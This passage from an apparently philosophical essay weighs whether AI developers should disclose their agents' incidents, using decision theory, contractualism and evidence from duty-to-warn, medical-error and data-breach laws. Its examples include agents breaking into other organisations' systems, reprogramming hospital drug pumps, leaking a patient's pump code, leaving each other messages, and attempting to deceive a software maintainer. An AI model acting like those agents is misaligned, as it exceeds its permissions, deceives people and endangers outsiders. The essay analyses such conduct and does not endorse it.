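The more natural way to avoid this conclusion is to limit how bad any outcome can be. If nothing could be worse than a billion units, a 10-unit loss of trust would outweigh any chance of harm below one in 100 million. But Beckstead and Thomas doubt that badness has a limit, because an extra year of suffering does not seem less bad when there has already been a great deal of it. Limits on value also make our decisions depend on unrelated things. If goodness had an upper limit, and wonderful things had happened long ago in remote galaxies, lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty might be nearly worthless, which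 they find implausible. A limit on badness has a similar problem, because the value of warning a hospital could depend on how much suffering there had been on another planet.

Every solution to the paradox has drawbacks, but most decisions about AI incidents do not require one. People routinely insure against house fires, which are also unlikely, and a developer should likewise take a 0.6 per cent chance at face value. When someone appeals to a one-in-a-billion chance, the developer can reasonably ask how the incident would lead to the catastrophe and which step disclosure would prevent. If there is an answer, the chance may turn out to be much higher than one in a billion. If there isn't, there is no more reason to think that disclosure would prevent a catastrophe than that it would cause one.

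### When nobody knows the chances

So far the examples have given the developer exact probabilities. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* distinguishes three situations. Under *risk*, we know the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Under *uncertainty*, we know the outcomes but have no precise probabilities. Under *ignorance*, we do not know all the outcomes. A developer that finds an unfamiliar kind of behaviour in its agents will usually face uncertainty or ignorance.

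Precautionary principles are meant for these situations. Under the weak version in the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation. Applied to AI incidents, this principle would stop a developer from keeping an incident confidential on the grounds that the harm is only possible, but it would not settle how much trust the developer should give up.

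A group of scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists wrote a stronger version of the precautionary principle at the Wingspread conference in 1998. It puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity, not on the public, and requires a decision process that includes "potentially affected parties". This comes close to the risk-creator view. An organisation that might be affected can hardly take part in a decision about an incident it doesn't know about.

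The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, also describes the strongest versions of the principle as placing the burden of proof on those who create potential risks. He is their best-known critic. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he objects that every course of action carries some possible risk, so a strong principle forbids all of them. For example, a developer may help attackers by publishing a flaw or leave victims exposed by hiding it. Defenders reply that Sunstein attacks a version nobody needs to hold, and that a sensible principle compares the threats on both sides. That is fair, but a developer then needs a way to compare them.

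One way is *maximin*, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad and requires no probabilities. It favours disclosure in the original example, where the worst outcome of disclosing is −10 and the worst outcome of silence is −1,000. Many people assume it always would. But suppose the developer does not know whether the company would act on a warning.

| | Harm happens unless the company is warned | Harm happens anyway | No harm happens |
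|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | −10 | −1,010 | −10 |
| Silence | −1,000 | −1,000 | 0 |

The worst outcome of disclosing is now −1,010, so maximin favours silence. This seems perverse, since disclosure might turn out 990 units better than silence and can never turn out more than 10 units worse. A different rule, *minimax regret*, gives a more sensible answer. Under this rule, one calculates how far each option falls short of the better one in each column, then picks the option whose largest shortfall is smaller. The largest shortfall is 990 for silence and 10 for disclosure, so the developer should disclose.

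Philosophers disagree about which of these rules is precautionary. Hansson, whose work on risk supports the risk-creator view, discusses a dying lake. A chemical treatment might save the lake or might achieve nothing, and it would certainly harm the animals that drink from it. Minimax regret favours the treatment. Maximin rejects it, because the worst case is a dead lake with poisoned water. Hansson defends maximin because he takes precaution to mean avoiding the worst case. His position is consistent, but under it a developer's silence would count as "precautionary" whenever a warning might fail.

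Gardiner does not defend maximin as a general rule. In a 2006 paper he draws on the political philosopher John Rawls to set four conditions for using it:

1. Nobody can know how likely the outcomes are, or any estimate would be extremely unreliable.
2. The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
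4. The outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

Suppose an agent has altered files in a hospital's network, and the developer cannot tell what the files control. The developer can't reliably estimate the probability of harm, but patients could die, and it knows from its logs that the changes happened. The first, third and fourth conditions therefore hold, as long as the hospital can make itself safe by disconnecting the machines. If it can't, disclosure has an unacceptable outcome too. The second condition is harder to judge. The gain from silence is the trust that the developer keeps, which might matter a great deal to a company about to sell shares to the public but would not matter to the hospital's patients. If only the developer's preferences counted, it could avoid the principle by valuing that gain highly enough, so the condition has to count the preferences of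 the people at risk as well.

Gardiner's conditions do not apply to the German wiki, because some unwanted posts on a hobby site are not an unacceptable outcome. They also do not settle whether the UK AI Security Institute should have publicly described how its agents tried to deceive a software maintainer, because silence and publication could end equally badly.

These conditions depend heavily on the word *credible*. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster points out that scholars who otherwise disagree about precaution accept that it is warranted only for realistic possibilities. This excludes a one-in-a-billion catastrophe, but deciding whether a possibility is realistic seems to require at least a rough idea of how likely it is. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) makes the broader objection that various practices in navigation match our intuitions about precaution better than Gardiner's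 single principle does.

Buchak has a different complaint, that such principles can demand nothing when a harm falls just short of "serious" and a great deal when it is slightly worse. In her theory the weight on a harm rises smoothly. But her theory needs probabilities, and she leaves open what a group should do when these are imprecise. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* separates two reasons for attending to the worst case. Someone may give extra weight to bad outcomes even when she knows the odds, or she may not know the odds and decide to assume they are unfavourable.

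Suppose a developer knows only that the chance of harm is between 0.1 and 3 per cent, and that a warning would prevent it. If the harm would be 1,000 units, the warning averts an expected 1 to 30 units. A pessimist would assume 30 and disclose if the loss of trust were 10. But the developer may be just as unsure about the loss of trust, which could be anything from 2 to 100. If it is pessimistic about that too, it will assume 100 and keep quiet. Pessimism therefore favours disclosure here only if the developer applies it to the harm alone.

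There is some reason to treat the two differently. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes work by another philosopher, Daniel Steel, who examined past decisions about environmental and health risks. He found that governments had often waited too long to act and that serious, persistent harm had followed. In supposed cases of excessive precaution, they had often not regulated at all, or had taken cheap and reversible steps, such as requiring a warning label on products containing saccharin. Steel attributes this pattern partly to a conflict between an influential party's short-term profits and uncertain or distant harm to others. AI developers face the same conflict when they estimate the effects of their own incidents. However, Steel's cases come from other fields, and a loss of trust is harder to reverse than a labeling requirement.

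### What a developer would have to find out

To use expected value, a developer has to estimate the chance of harm with and without a warning, the size of the harm, and how much trust a warning would lose. It will not be able to estimate a chance as precisely as 0.6 per cent from experience. It would need a couple of thousand comparable incidents to distinguish 0.6 per cent from the break-even point of 1 per cent by counting past cases. California alleges that OpenAI has had more than 80. At either rate, 80 incidents would probably include no more than one that did serious harm.

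The affected organisation can usually judge the harm better than the developer, since it knows what the stolen login details give access to and how quickly it could change them. The developer can better estimate the loss of trust, but it also has an interest in overestimating it. It also has to compare the two on a common scale, which is difficult when one is an injured patient and the other is a partner that now shares less information.

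Buchak's theory requires all of these estimates and also the risk attitudes of the people affected. The Risk Principle supplies a cautious default, but nobody has established exactly how cautious a reasonable person can be. Under tail discounting, the developer doesn't have to estimate chances that are clearly below the limit, but it still has to estimate larger ones. If its best estimate is "somewhere between 0.1 and 3 per cent" and the limit is 1 per cent, it doesn't know whether it may ignore the chance. Tail discounting also gives no reason to set the limit at 1 per cent rather than 0.01 per cent.

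Maximin and minimax regret require no probabilities, but they require a list of possible outcomes. A developer can write a fairly good list for a familiar problem such as a leaked password. In June 2026, the developer would have struggled to write one for agents that were leaving one another messages, because few people would have thought to include an attack on another company. Gardiner's conditions also require the developer to judge which outcomes are credible and which are unacceptable to the people at risk, whom it has not yet consulted.

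A developer can often decide without exact figures by working out the break-even point. In the original example, it has to ask whether disclosure would lower the chance of harm by more than 1 percentage point, and it may not know. Suppose a private email to the affected company would protect it just as well but lose only 0.5 units of trust. The break-even point would fall to 0.05 percentage points, or 1 in 2,000. The developer would then have good reason to send the email whether the true chance was 0.6 per cent or 1 per cent, and it might learn from the company's reply which figure was closer.

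## Weighing by what can be justified to each person affected

Expected value adds up everyone's losses, so it can favour letting one person die to spare enough other people a small inconvenience. Some philosophers object that nobody suffers the total. Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018) quotes C. S. Lewis's example of two people sitting side by side with equally bad toothaches. Neither person feels twice the pain, even though one can say that the room contains twice as much.

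The best-known alternative is *contractualism*, which the philosopher T. M. Scanlon set out in *What We Owe to Each Other*. On this theory, an action is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject every principle that would permit it. People may object to a principle only because of how living under it would affect their own lives, and they must take other people's objections into account.

Scanlon's most famous example is an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. Equipment has fallen on Jones's arm, crushing his hand and giving him extremely painful shocks. To free him, rescuers would have to turn off the transmitter for 15 minutes during a World Cup match that has an hour left to run. His injury will not get worse if they wait. Scanlon thinks they should free him at once, however many people are watching, because no viewer would lose anything comparable to what Jones is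 suffering. (Chris Bertram, who reproduces the passage in his blog post *Philosophers and the World Cup* (2006), doubts that most people would agree.)

Scanlon used to compare only the strongest objection on each side. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism* (2025) he calls this a mistake, because it could not properly explain why a rescuer should save five people on one rock rather than one person on another. He now thinks that equal objections can cancel each other in pairs, so if the rescuer saves the one, four of the five still have an unanswered objection. But he still thinks a viewer's enjoyment of a match does not count at all against severe pain. The station broadcasting the match may have promised viewers no interruptions, even for payment, but the need to rescue a man overrides that promise. If the engineers only wanted to do routine maintenance, the promise would still bind the station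 and the number of viewers would matter.

Many losses of trust are small for each person, like the disappointment of viewers whose broadcast is interrupted to rescue Jones. A developer could not justify leaving an outsider in agony by pointing to a million users who would otherwise trust its products slightly less. But Jones's rescuers know he is in pain, whereas a developer often knows only that somebody might be harmed.

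### Three vaccines and a million children

Contractualists disagree about how to treat risk. *Ex ante* contractualism discounts each person's complaint by how unlikely they were, beforehand, to suffer the harm, while *ex post* contractualism counts the full complaint of whoever is harmed. Johann Frick defends the ex ante version in *Contractualism and social risk* (2015), and Rüger, a critic, describes Frick's main example.

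A virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine, and doctors can produce only one of three:

- Vaccine 1 saves every child, but the virus leaves each of them with one paralysed leg.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1 per cent chance of dying.
- Vaccine 3 lets 999,000 children survive unharmed but will not work for the other 1,000, and the doctors know who they are.

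With Vaccine 2, about 1,000 children will probably die, and at least one is practically certain to. A child who dies has a much stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg, so ex post contractualism favours Vaccine 1. Beforehand, however, each child's complaint against Vaccine 2 is only a thousandth as strong as a complaint against certain death, and weaker than a complaint against a certain paralysed leg. Ex ante contractualism therefore favours Vaccine 2. It ranks Vaccine 3 last, because 1,000 particular children would face certain death.

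Frick supports this by considering one child at a time. Suppose Ann's life would be worth 10 in full health, 8 with a paralysed leg and 0 if she died. Vaccine 1 gives her 8, and Vaccine 2 gives her an expected 0.999 × 10 = 9.99. Someone who cared only about Ann would choose Vaccine 2, and the same is true of every other child. If a child then dies, the doctors can honestly say that they did what was best for that child, given what they knew. Rüger finds this argument "very seductive" but rejects it.

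### One leaked code and an unknown patient

Suppose a developer's agent has posted online the access code for somebody's insulin pump. The code belongs to one of 10,000 patients, but the developer does not know which one. The maker of the pumps has gone out of business, so only a public announcement would get the patients to change their codes. If the developer says nothing, a stranger will use the code and do the patient 1,000 units of harm. If it makes the announcement, each of the 50,000 people who use its health app will trust the app less and lose 0.5 units of benefit from it. (All the figures are invented.)

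Before the attack, each patient has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the victim, so each has a complaint of 0.1 against silence. Each user has a larger complaint, 0.5, against disclosure, so ex ante contractualism favours silence. Under ex post contractualism, the developer should disclose, because the victim's complaint is 1,000 and no user's is more than 0.5.

| Method | Loss from silence | Loss from disclosure | Better option | If the app has only 1,000 users |
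|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 1,000 | 25,000 | Silence | Disclosure (1,000 against 500) |
| Ex ante | 0.1 | 0.5 | Silence | Silence |
| Ex post | 1,000 | 0.5 | Disclosure | Disclosure |
| Ex ante, with the patient named | 1,000 | 0.5 | Disclosure | Disclosure |

The last column is awkward for the ex ante version. Contractualists refuse to add up losses partly to protect individuals from large numbers of people with trivial complaints. But if the app has only 1,000 users, adding up the losses would protect the patient and ex ante contractualism would not, because it spreads her complaint over 10,000 people and then compares one person's share with one user's loss.

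Frick's argument about Ann also gives little support to silence here. Every child who runs the risk of Vaccine 2 also gets its benefit. In the pump case, the patients bear the risk and the app's users get the benefit, so the developer can't tell the injured patient that it did what was best for her. The developer could say this only if the patients were the users, since each of them would then lose 0.5 from disclosure and only an expected 0.1 from silence.

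Scanlon judges general principles rather than single decisions, and he gives a lot of weight to security, meaning people's justified confidence that others will not treat them in certain ways. If developers followed a policy of silence, nobody could be confident of hearing about a danger to their own insulin pump. Even people whom no agent ever harmed would lose that confidence. This loss counts against the argument a defender of silence might make, that the policy could still be best for each person over a lifetime because everyone is sometimes a user and sometimes an outsider.

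So far the attack has been certain if the developer keeps quiet. Suppose instead that there is only a 2 per cent chance that anyone will use the code. In *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* (2012), the legal scholar Barbara Fried argues that principles which reject adding up would "rule out all action" if people applied them to ordinary risks. Ex post contractualists face this problem if they ignore the low probability and count the full complaint of anybody who might be harmed. For example, the announcement itself might frighten a patient into a fatal mistake with the pump, so the developer could neither speak nor keep quiet.

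Rüger thinks ex post contractualists can avoid this by taking into account how likely it is that *anyone* will have the complaint. If the developer multiplies the 1,000 units by the 2 per cent chance of an attack, but does not divide the result among the 10,000 patients, the complaint against silence is 20, still far more than 0.5. Disclosure remains the better choice unless the chance of an attack falls below 0.05 per cent.

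This version deals less well with a disaster that would strike everyone together. Suppose an incident reveals a flaw with a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing a million people, and each death is a loss of 1,000 units. The expected number of deaths is ten. But each person's complaint is only 1,000 ÷ 100,000 = 0.01, and the chance that anyone will have the full complaint is also 1 in 100,000. On both versions, a user's loss of 0.5 would then outweigh these complaints. Emma J. Curran makes a similar argument about the long-term future. According to *Summary: Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*, she thinks that on either version, efforts to prevent catastrophes answer only weak complaints from future people. A contractualist who wants developers to disclose such flaws would probably have to let the number of people affected count in some way.

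### When the developer can name the patient

If the developer learns that the code belongs to a patient called Maria, her complaint against silence rises from 0.1 to 1,000, and the other 9,999 patients no longer have a complaint. Ex ante contractualism then favours disclosure, even though the pump, the stranger and the harm are the same as before.

People often care more about an *identified victim*, whose name they know, than about a *statistical victim*, who is bound to exist but could be anyone. Frick thinks there can be a moral basis for this. In his example, a mining company can rescue Jones, a trapped miner, or spend the money on safety work that would cut the risk of a fatal accident from 3 to 1 per cent for each of 100 other miners. The safety work would save two lives on average. But Jones will certainly die without help, and no other miner can complain of more than a 2-percentage-point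 difference in risk, so Frick would rescue Jones. His paper *Treatment versus prevention in the fight against HIV/AIDS* applies the distinction to health policy, where governments might save more people by spending money on prevention instead of on drugs that keep present patients alive.

Even Frick thinks the ex ante version "goes too far" if there are 1,000 other miners, because rescuing Jones would then lead to about 20 deaths. He would bring in other moral principles there, such as concern for the total loss of life. Rüger replies that ex post contractualists could do the same whenever their theory gave an unwelcome answer, and that a theory which needs other principles so often is not worth much.

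Rüger's main objection is that Frick's theory makes too much depend on what the decision-maker happens to know. He imagines a villain who has put 26 hostages in glass boxes. Zeta's box is ordinary glass, and the other 25 are heavy glass. You must choose whether the villain shoots at Zeta, who will die, or at the other 25, who will survive with a minor but permanent disfigurement. A contractualist would save Zeta, since nobody else stands to lose nearly as much.

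Now suppose the boxes are opaque, and nobody knows who is in the weak one. Each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being there. If a disfigured life is worth 9.5 and an unharmed one 10, shooting at the weak box gives each hostage an expected value of 25/26 × 10 = 9.62. Shooting at the others gives each 9.52. Ex ante contractualism therefore requires you to let the villain kill the person in the weak box. Rüger can't see why making the boxes opaque should change what you ought to do, and it is hard to disagree with him.

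The objection matters in practice because a developer can often decide how much it knows. It might be able to find Maria's name by searching its logs for an hour. If ignorance weakened her complaint, the developer would have a reason not to look. Frick's theory partly guards against this. In one of his cases, doctors could find out which children a vaccine will not help only by using a very expensive test. He thinks they may go ahead without it because there are justifiable limits on what they must spend to gather information. A developer that could identify Maria in an hour could not appeal to those limits. But if its logs did not identify her, Frick's theory would still permit silence, even though she would be in just as much danger.

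*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting complaints by the objective risk each person faces instead of by what the decision-maker knows. The code was Maria's all along, so on this approach her complaint was never only 0.1, and the developer should have disclosed from the start. But it may be impossible to say what the objective risk is, and Rüger doubts that objective probabilities of the relevant kind exist. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, would count both the harms people suffer and the risks they live with. That would also give weight to Maria's injury, even if no one could have identified her beforehand.

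The ex ante version also has trouble explaining what the developer would owe Maria after an attack. According to *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, this version fails to show why the victims of risky but useful practices should receive reasonable compensation. If nobody had a strong enough complaint when the developer chose silence, it is unclear why bad luck should give Maria one. Yet most people would think the developer owed her something, at least an explanation.

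### When small losses may be added together

Many people want to add up different people's losses in some cases but not in others. *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio* (Horton 2020) illustrates this with two choices. In the first, you can save either one person from death or a group of others from paralysis. In the second, the group faces migraines instead. Many people think you should save the group from paralysis if it is large enough, but that you should not save a group of any size from migraines if it means letting the one person die.

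*Limited aggregation* is the view that they are right. Hart (2024) explains in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* that it sometimes requires us to add up weaker claims against a stronger one and sometimes forbids it. In the version that the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve defends, small losses may be added up against a great one only if they are *relevant* to it. The title of one of his papers, *Why One Should Count Only Claims with Which One Can Sympathize*, suggests judging relevance by whether we can sympathise with the claim. We can easily sympathise with someone who would let a stranger die to avoid being paralysed, but much less easily with someone who would do so to avoid a migraine.

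On this view, much depends on how a loss of trust would affect people. If the app's users would merely feel less at ease, their losses are irrelevant when weighed against Maria's, and the developer should disclose whether there are 1,000 users or a billion. But suppose the app reminds people to take their heart medicine, and 300 of them would stop using it and become seriously ill. Their losses are relevant, and together they might outweigh hers. A developer that relied on limited aggregation to justify silence would therefore have to find out how the lost trust would hurt somebody, rather than just predict that trust would fall.

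Van Gils argues in a doctoral thesis that the relevance test works only when there are no more than two groups of competing claimants. An AI incident could easily involve three. For example, an outsider might die, some staff might lose their jobs, and many users might be slightly worse off. The users' losses might be relevant when compared with the staff's, and the staff's when compared with the outsider's death, but the users' losses might not be relevant when compared with that death. It is then unclear whether the developer should count the users' losses.

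Horton argues that no view of this kind can be adequate, because of what happens when risks accumulate. In each of a series of invented incidents, a developer can either spare one user a loss of 0.5 or protect one outsider from a 1 in 10,000 chance of a 1,000-unit harm. The outsider's expected loss is only 0.1, and people routinely take risks of this size for small benefits, so it seems reasonable to spare the user. After 100,000 such decisions, the developer has spared 100,000 users a trivial loss, and about ten outsiders have suffered grave harm. Limited aggregation seems to permit each of these decisions, but it would have forbidden the developer to make them all as a single choice, because that would trade grave harms for trivial ones.

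Wu replies in *Aggregation and Reductio* that the trouble comes from assuming that our judgments about separate decisions must fit our judgment about the whole series. Risk is not the source, since similar arguments apply when every outcome is certain. Wu rejects the assumption, partly because it conflicts with common intuitions about what people are free to do for their own sake. This may save limited aggregation as a theory, but it doesn't help a developer much. A company that expects to face the same choice repeatedly needs one policy for all the cases. If it expects 100,000 of them, it knows when it adopts the policy that about ten people will be harmed as a result.

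### Promises and other absolute duties

Someone who holds the strict view may think that an evaluator who has promised to keep a developer's secrets must keep them whatever happens to anyone else, which would make this weighing irrelevant. Philosophers call a duty *absolute* if nothing can override it.

Scanlon does not think promises create absolute duties. A person in desperate need could reasonably reject a principle under which promises had no exceptions. But people who rely on promises could reject a principle under which a promise lapses whenever breaking it would do slightly more good, because such promises would be worthless. The right principle therefore has an exception for serious need. Scanlon doesn't think anyone can specify in advance how serious the need must be. The threshold depends partly on how far the exception would weaken people's ability to rely on one another's word.

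An evaluator who discovers that an agent has reprogrammed a hospital's drug pumps could therefore warn the hospital. The developer could not reasonably insist on a promise of confidentiality that covered such a case, though it could still rely on her to keep its trade secrets. On Scanlon's account, she does not have to weigh her duty to the developer against her duty to the patients, because the principle behind promises already contains an exception for cases like this one.

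The philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith have raised a problem about uncertainty for those who believe in absolute duties. Suppose the evaluator has an absolute duty not to break a promise of confidentiality, and wants to warn a hospital about a flaw. She thinks there is a 4 per cent chance that her promise covers the information. If she must avoid any chance of breaking her promise, she can hardly tell anyone about her work, so she sets a limit and decides that she may speak if the chance is below 5 per cent.

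She may then warn the hospital. The next week she wants to warn a bank about a different developer's agent, and again there is a 4 per cent chance that a promise forbids it. On its own, this warning is also allowed. But the chance that at least one of the two warnings breaks a promise is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84 per cent, which is over her limit, so it seems she may send either warning but not both. A different limit would have the same problem, because enough small chances would together exceed it.

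A defender of absolute duties can reply that she owes each promise to a particular developer. Neither developer faces more than a 4 per cent chance that she will break her promise to it, and neither can complain about a risk she took with the other. She should therefore apply the limit to each promise separately and ignore the combined figure. This fits the contractualist idea of justifying an action to each person. But if she follows this rule and sends 100 such warnings, each about a different developer, she has about a 98 per cent chance of breaking at least one promise and so violating a duty she considers absolute.

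Someone who believes in an absolute duty to warn can give the same reply. A developer that believed it must never leave anyone in mortal danger without telling them would also need to set a level of risk below which it didn't have to warn, and could apply that level to each outsider separately. It could then say nothing to thousands of people who each faced a very small risk, knowing that some of them would probably die.

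### Whether a company can have a complaint

A developer that keeps an incident quiet to protect its reputation may not be protecting anyone whose complaint counts. Scanlon allows people to reject a principle only for personal reasons, and he excludes the reasons of a group as such. A company cannot itself suffer, so damage to its reputation matters because of the effects on staff, shareholders, customers and others who depend on the company.

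The total can therefore be misleading. Suppose an announcement would cut a company's value by $1 billion. If the founder owns a fifth of the shares, she loses $200 million, and 200,000 other shareholders lose an average of $4,000 each. She loses the most money but may not have the strongest complaint. Scanlon is inclined to agree with the philosopher Derek Parfit that the strength of a person's complaint can depend on how badly off that person would otherwise be. A cleaner who lost her job because of the announcement could have a stronger complaint than a founder who was still a billionaire.

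This gives small companies a better case for silence than large ones. If an announcement bankrupted a start-up, 40 people might lose their jobs. Those losses are serious and might weigh against an outsider's loss of some savings, though probably not against an outsider's death. However, the start-up's AI agents could harm outsiders just as much as a large company's could.

The law treats companies as persons that can own property, sign contracts and sue people, but this doesn't by itself show that a company has a complaint of its own. Contracts matter in Scanlon's theory because individual people need to be able to rely on them. If a company did have its own complaint, a developer would have to be careful not to count the same $1 billion twice, once as the company's loss and once as its shareholders'.

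Under the same test, an organisation that agents break into has no complaint of its own, but the people affected might. Hugging Face's staff might have a complaint against OpenAI, and so might the customers whose datasets the intruders accessed. The volunteer who had to delete 17,000 unwanted posts from the German wiki by hand could also complain. If an agent copied only worthless test files from a company's server and caused nobody there any extra work, there might be no one with much of a complaint, but the developer would often have to ask the company to find that out.

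## Whether disclosure damages trust, and for how long

The evidence only partly supports the assumption behind the argument for silence, that disclosing an incident does certain and lasting damage to trust. Some evidence shows lasting damage when a law makes professionals reveal what people confide in them. When organisations reveal their own failures, the measured losses are mostly small or brief, and at one large hospital system the number of lawsuits fell. Hardly any of this evidence comes from AI companies.

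### Whose trust a developer could lose

If disclosure makes staff and partners less candid, the developer learns of fewer dangers, which could harm outsiders. Customers might cancel their contracts, which costs the developer money but usually leaves outsiders no worse off. Regulators might inspect the company more often, and voters might support stricter laws. A developer may dread both, but they could well make outsiders safer.

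Some losses of trust are also deserved. Suppose a hospital stops using a developer's agent after learning that the agent broke into another hospital's computer systems. The developer loses a customer, but the hospital avoids a risk it did not know it was taking. Correcting its mistaken trust does the hospital no harm, unless it overreacts and gives up a tool that was saving lives. So a survey that found less confidence in a developer after an announcement would not prove that the announcement did damage, because the public might simply have become better informed.

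### Duty-to-warn laws and homicide

Kipnis and Justice Clark predicted that if therapists had to report dangerous patients, more people would be hurt. The economist Griffin Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, tested this prediction using American homicide rates. After *Tarasoff*, some states required therapists to warn potential victims, others allowed it, and a few did neither. Because states changed their laws in different years, Edwards could compare each state's homicide rate before and after the change while accounting for national trends. He found that a mandatory duty raised the homicide rate by 0.4 per 100,000 people, or about 5 per cent.

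This is a net figure, so it already accounts for any lives that warnings saved. If the figure is right and patients' reluctance to talk explains it, that reluctance led to more deaths than the warnings prevented.

An earlier version of the study, in Edwards (2011), *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law*, covers 1981 to 2003. The estimated rise in homicides is about 6 per cent if a law counts from the year it passed, and about 4.5 per cent if it counts from its first full year. For homicides in which the killer and the victim were not strangers, the rise is 10 to 13 per cent. That fits the theory, because therapists usually had to warn only victims they could identify.

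Edwards also looked for signs of coincidence. Homicides did not rise in the two years before a law took effect. When he tried to explain car theft, larceny and robbery by the same laws, he found about as many apparent effects as chance would produce. Duties created by courts and by legislatures had similar effects, which is reassuring, since a legislature might act because violence is already rising, but a court hearing a negligence case is less likely to. (He ran a further check on manslaughter, but the 2011 table repeats most of the homicide figures, apparently by mistake, so it is no help.)

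The finding still calls for caution because many states adopted duty-to-warn laws in the 1980s, when crack cocaine was driving up homicides in some cities. Edwards had no consistent measure of crack use, so he combined arrest figures from 1993 onwards with drug deaths for earlier years. If crack spread faster in states that had just adopted a duty to warn, he could have mistaken the drug's effect on homicides for the law's.

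The effect is also surprisingly large. Edwards cites an estimate that people with recent contact with mental health services commit about 10 per cent of homicides in Britain. If the American share was similar, a 5 per cent rise in all homicides would mean a 50 per cent rise in homicides by this group. People who avoided treatment altogether might account for some of the rise, but they are the least likely to have heard of the law, since most patients presumably learn about it from a therapist.

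One result in the 2011 version fits the theory badly. Courts in Alabama, Georgia, Hawaii and North Carolina had indicated that they would impose a duty to warn in a suitable case, but had not yet done so. After those rulings, homicides among people who knew each other were 16 to 18 per cent lower than Edwards's model would otherwise predict. If the prospect of a warning silences patients, homicides there should have risen slightly or stayed the same. Four states are too few to support a firm conclusion, but the result suggests that something other than the laws may have affected these figures.

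Even if the laws did cause the extra deaths, the reason is unclear. Patients may have hidden violent thoughts or avoided therapy. Therapists may also have turned away dangerous patients for fear of a lawsuit, in which case the deaths resulted mostly from liability rather than lost trust. In a 1978 survey that Edwards cites, a quarter of therapists reported that patients had become more reluctant to discuss violence. In a 1993 survey, 60 per cent thought patients were at least somewhat more reluctant to share sensitive information. But Edwards acknowledges that therapists had a reason to exaggerate, because they wanted to get rid of the duty.

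Laws that allowed therapists to warn but did not require it had no clear effect. The estimates are close to zero, but the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, so these laws could still have caused the same 5 per cent rise. Edwards recommends that states drop the duty or make it discretionary, but his figures are too imprecise to show that a discretionary rule would be safer.

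The estimates of duration, though, support those who defend confidentiality. The estimated rise was 5.3 per cent in a law's first two years and 5.6 per cent afterwards, so people did not seem to get used to the law. That makes sense, because a standing rule is as much a threat to each new patient as it was to the last, whereas people can forget a single disclosure or decide that it was exceptional.

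These results are a reason to worry about requiring evaluators or company doctors to report everything they hear. They are much less relevant to a developer that reports its own agent's break-in, because nobody told the developer about it in confidence. It is less clear whether they apply to the developer's engineers, who may keep quiet for fear of public blame even though the secret belongs to the company.

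### Open admission of medical errors in Michigan

Until 2001, the University of Michigan Health System typically passed injured patients' claims to its defence lawyers. After that, it admitted fault and offered compensation if an investigation found a medical error. If the investigation found none, the hospital explained why and defended itself vigorously. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) studied 1,131 claims made between 1995 and 2007.

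| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims a month, per 100,000 patient visits and discharges | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| New lawsuits a month, per 100,000 patient visits and discharges | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |
| Average liability costs per $1,000 of operating revenue | $18.91 | $7.78 |

After the hospital began admitting errors, it paid compensation on 43 per cent of claims, down from 50 per cent, and the average cost of a lawsuit fell from about $406,000 to about $228,000. Some doctors and risk managers had feared that admitting errors would lead to unlimited payouts. There was also no delayed wave of claims. The rate of claims had been stable before 2001, and it fell from then until the study ended six years later.

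It is harder to show that honesty caused the fall. Kachalia and colleagues had no comparison hospital, and malpractice claims declined across Michigan in the later years of the study. The hospital also used its investigations to improve care, so it may have injured fewer patients. And it offered compensation as well as disclosure, which gives people less reason to sue. Kachalia and colleagues conclude only that a hospital can run such a programme without increasing its claims and costs, which is enough to show that disclosure does not always bring more lawsuits.

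Lawsuits are only a rough measure of trust, since a patient might accept a settlement and never come back. But the study covers a loss that developers particularly fear. The Michigan hospital employed its own medical staff and had its own insurance company, so it could decide on its own to admit fault. A developer that controls both its agents and its public statements can do the same, though it would find this harder if its insurer, or a partner whose product contained the model, had to agree.

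The hospital also protected its staff. It usually settled in its own name, so individual doctors and nurses seldom appeared in the national databank of malpractice payments. It also encouraged them to involve its risk managers when something went wrong. A developer could protect its engineers in the same way. It would most want to know whether the hospital's staff reported more errors as a result, but Kachalia and colleagues did not measure this.

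### Stolen data and dangerous mines

Laws that require companies to tell people when their data is stolen are a closer parallel to AI break-ins. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, compared American states as they adopted such laws between 2002 and 2009. Using victims' complaints to the Federal Trade Commission, they estimated that the laws cut identity theft from data breaches by 6.1 per cent on average. People who receive a notice can freeze their credit or close accounts, and companies may also invest more in security to avoid having to send one.

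This estimate is rather fragile. A 2008 draft by Romanosky and colleagues found no statistically significant effect, according to HP Labs' *Data Breach Disclosure Laws Are Not so Effective in Reducing Identity Theft* (2008), and a later version put the effect at 5.7 per cent. Many victims never learn how a thief got their details, so it is hard to isolate the thefts that began with a breach. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) calls the question of whether these laws work "far from settled". The laws also differ in whom a company must tell and how it should judge the risk, as Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work* points out. A single average may therefore combine effective and ineffective laws.

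Research on how disclosure affects the company is more useful here, and Romanosky and colleagues review several such studies in a longer manuscript. One found that a company's share price fell by 0.6 per cent on the day it disclosed a privacy breach, but the effect was short-lived. Another found that in the year after a security breach, companies performed worse overall than those without one, but their sales grew more. There is also some evidence that consumers lose confidence in breached companies, and that repeated disclosures do more damage to a company's reputation.

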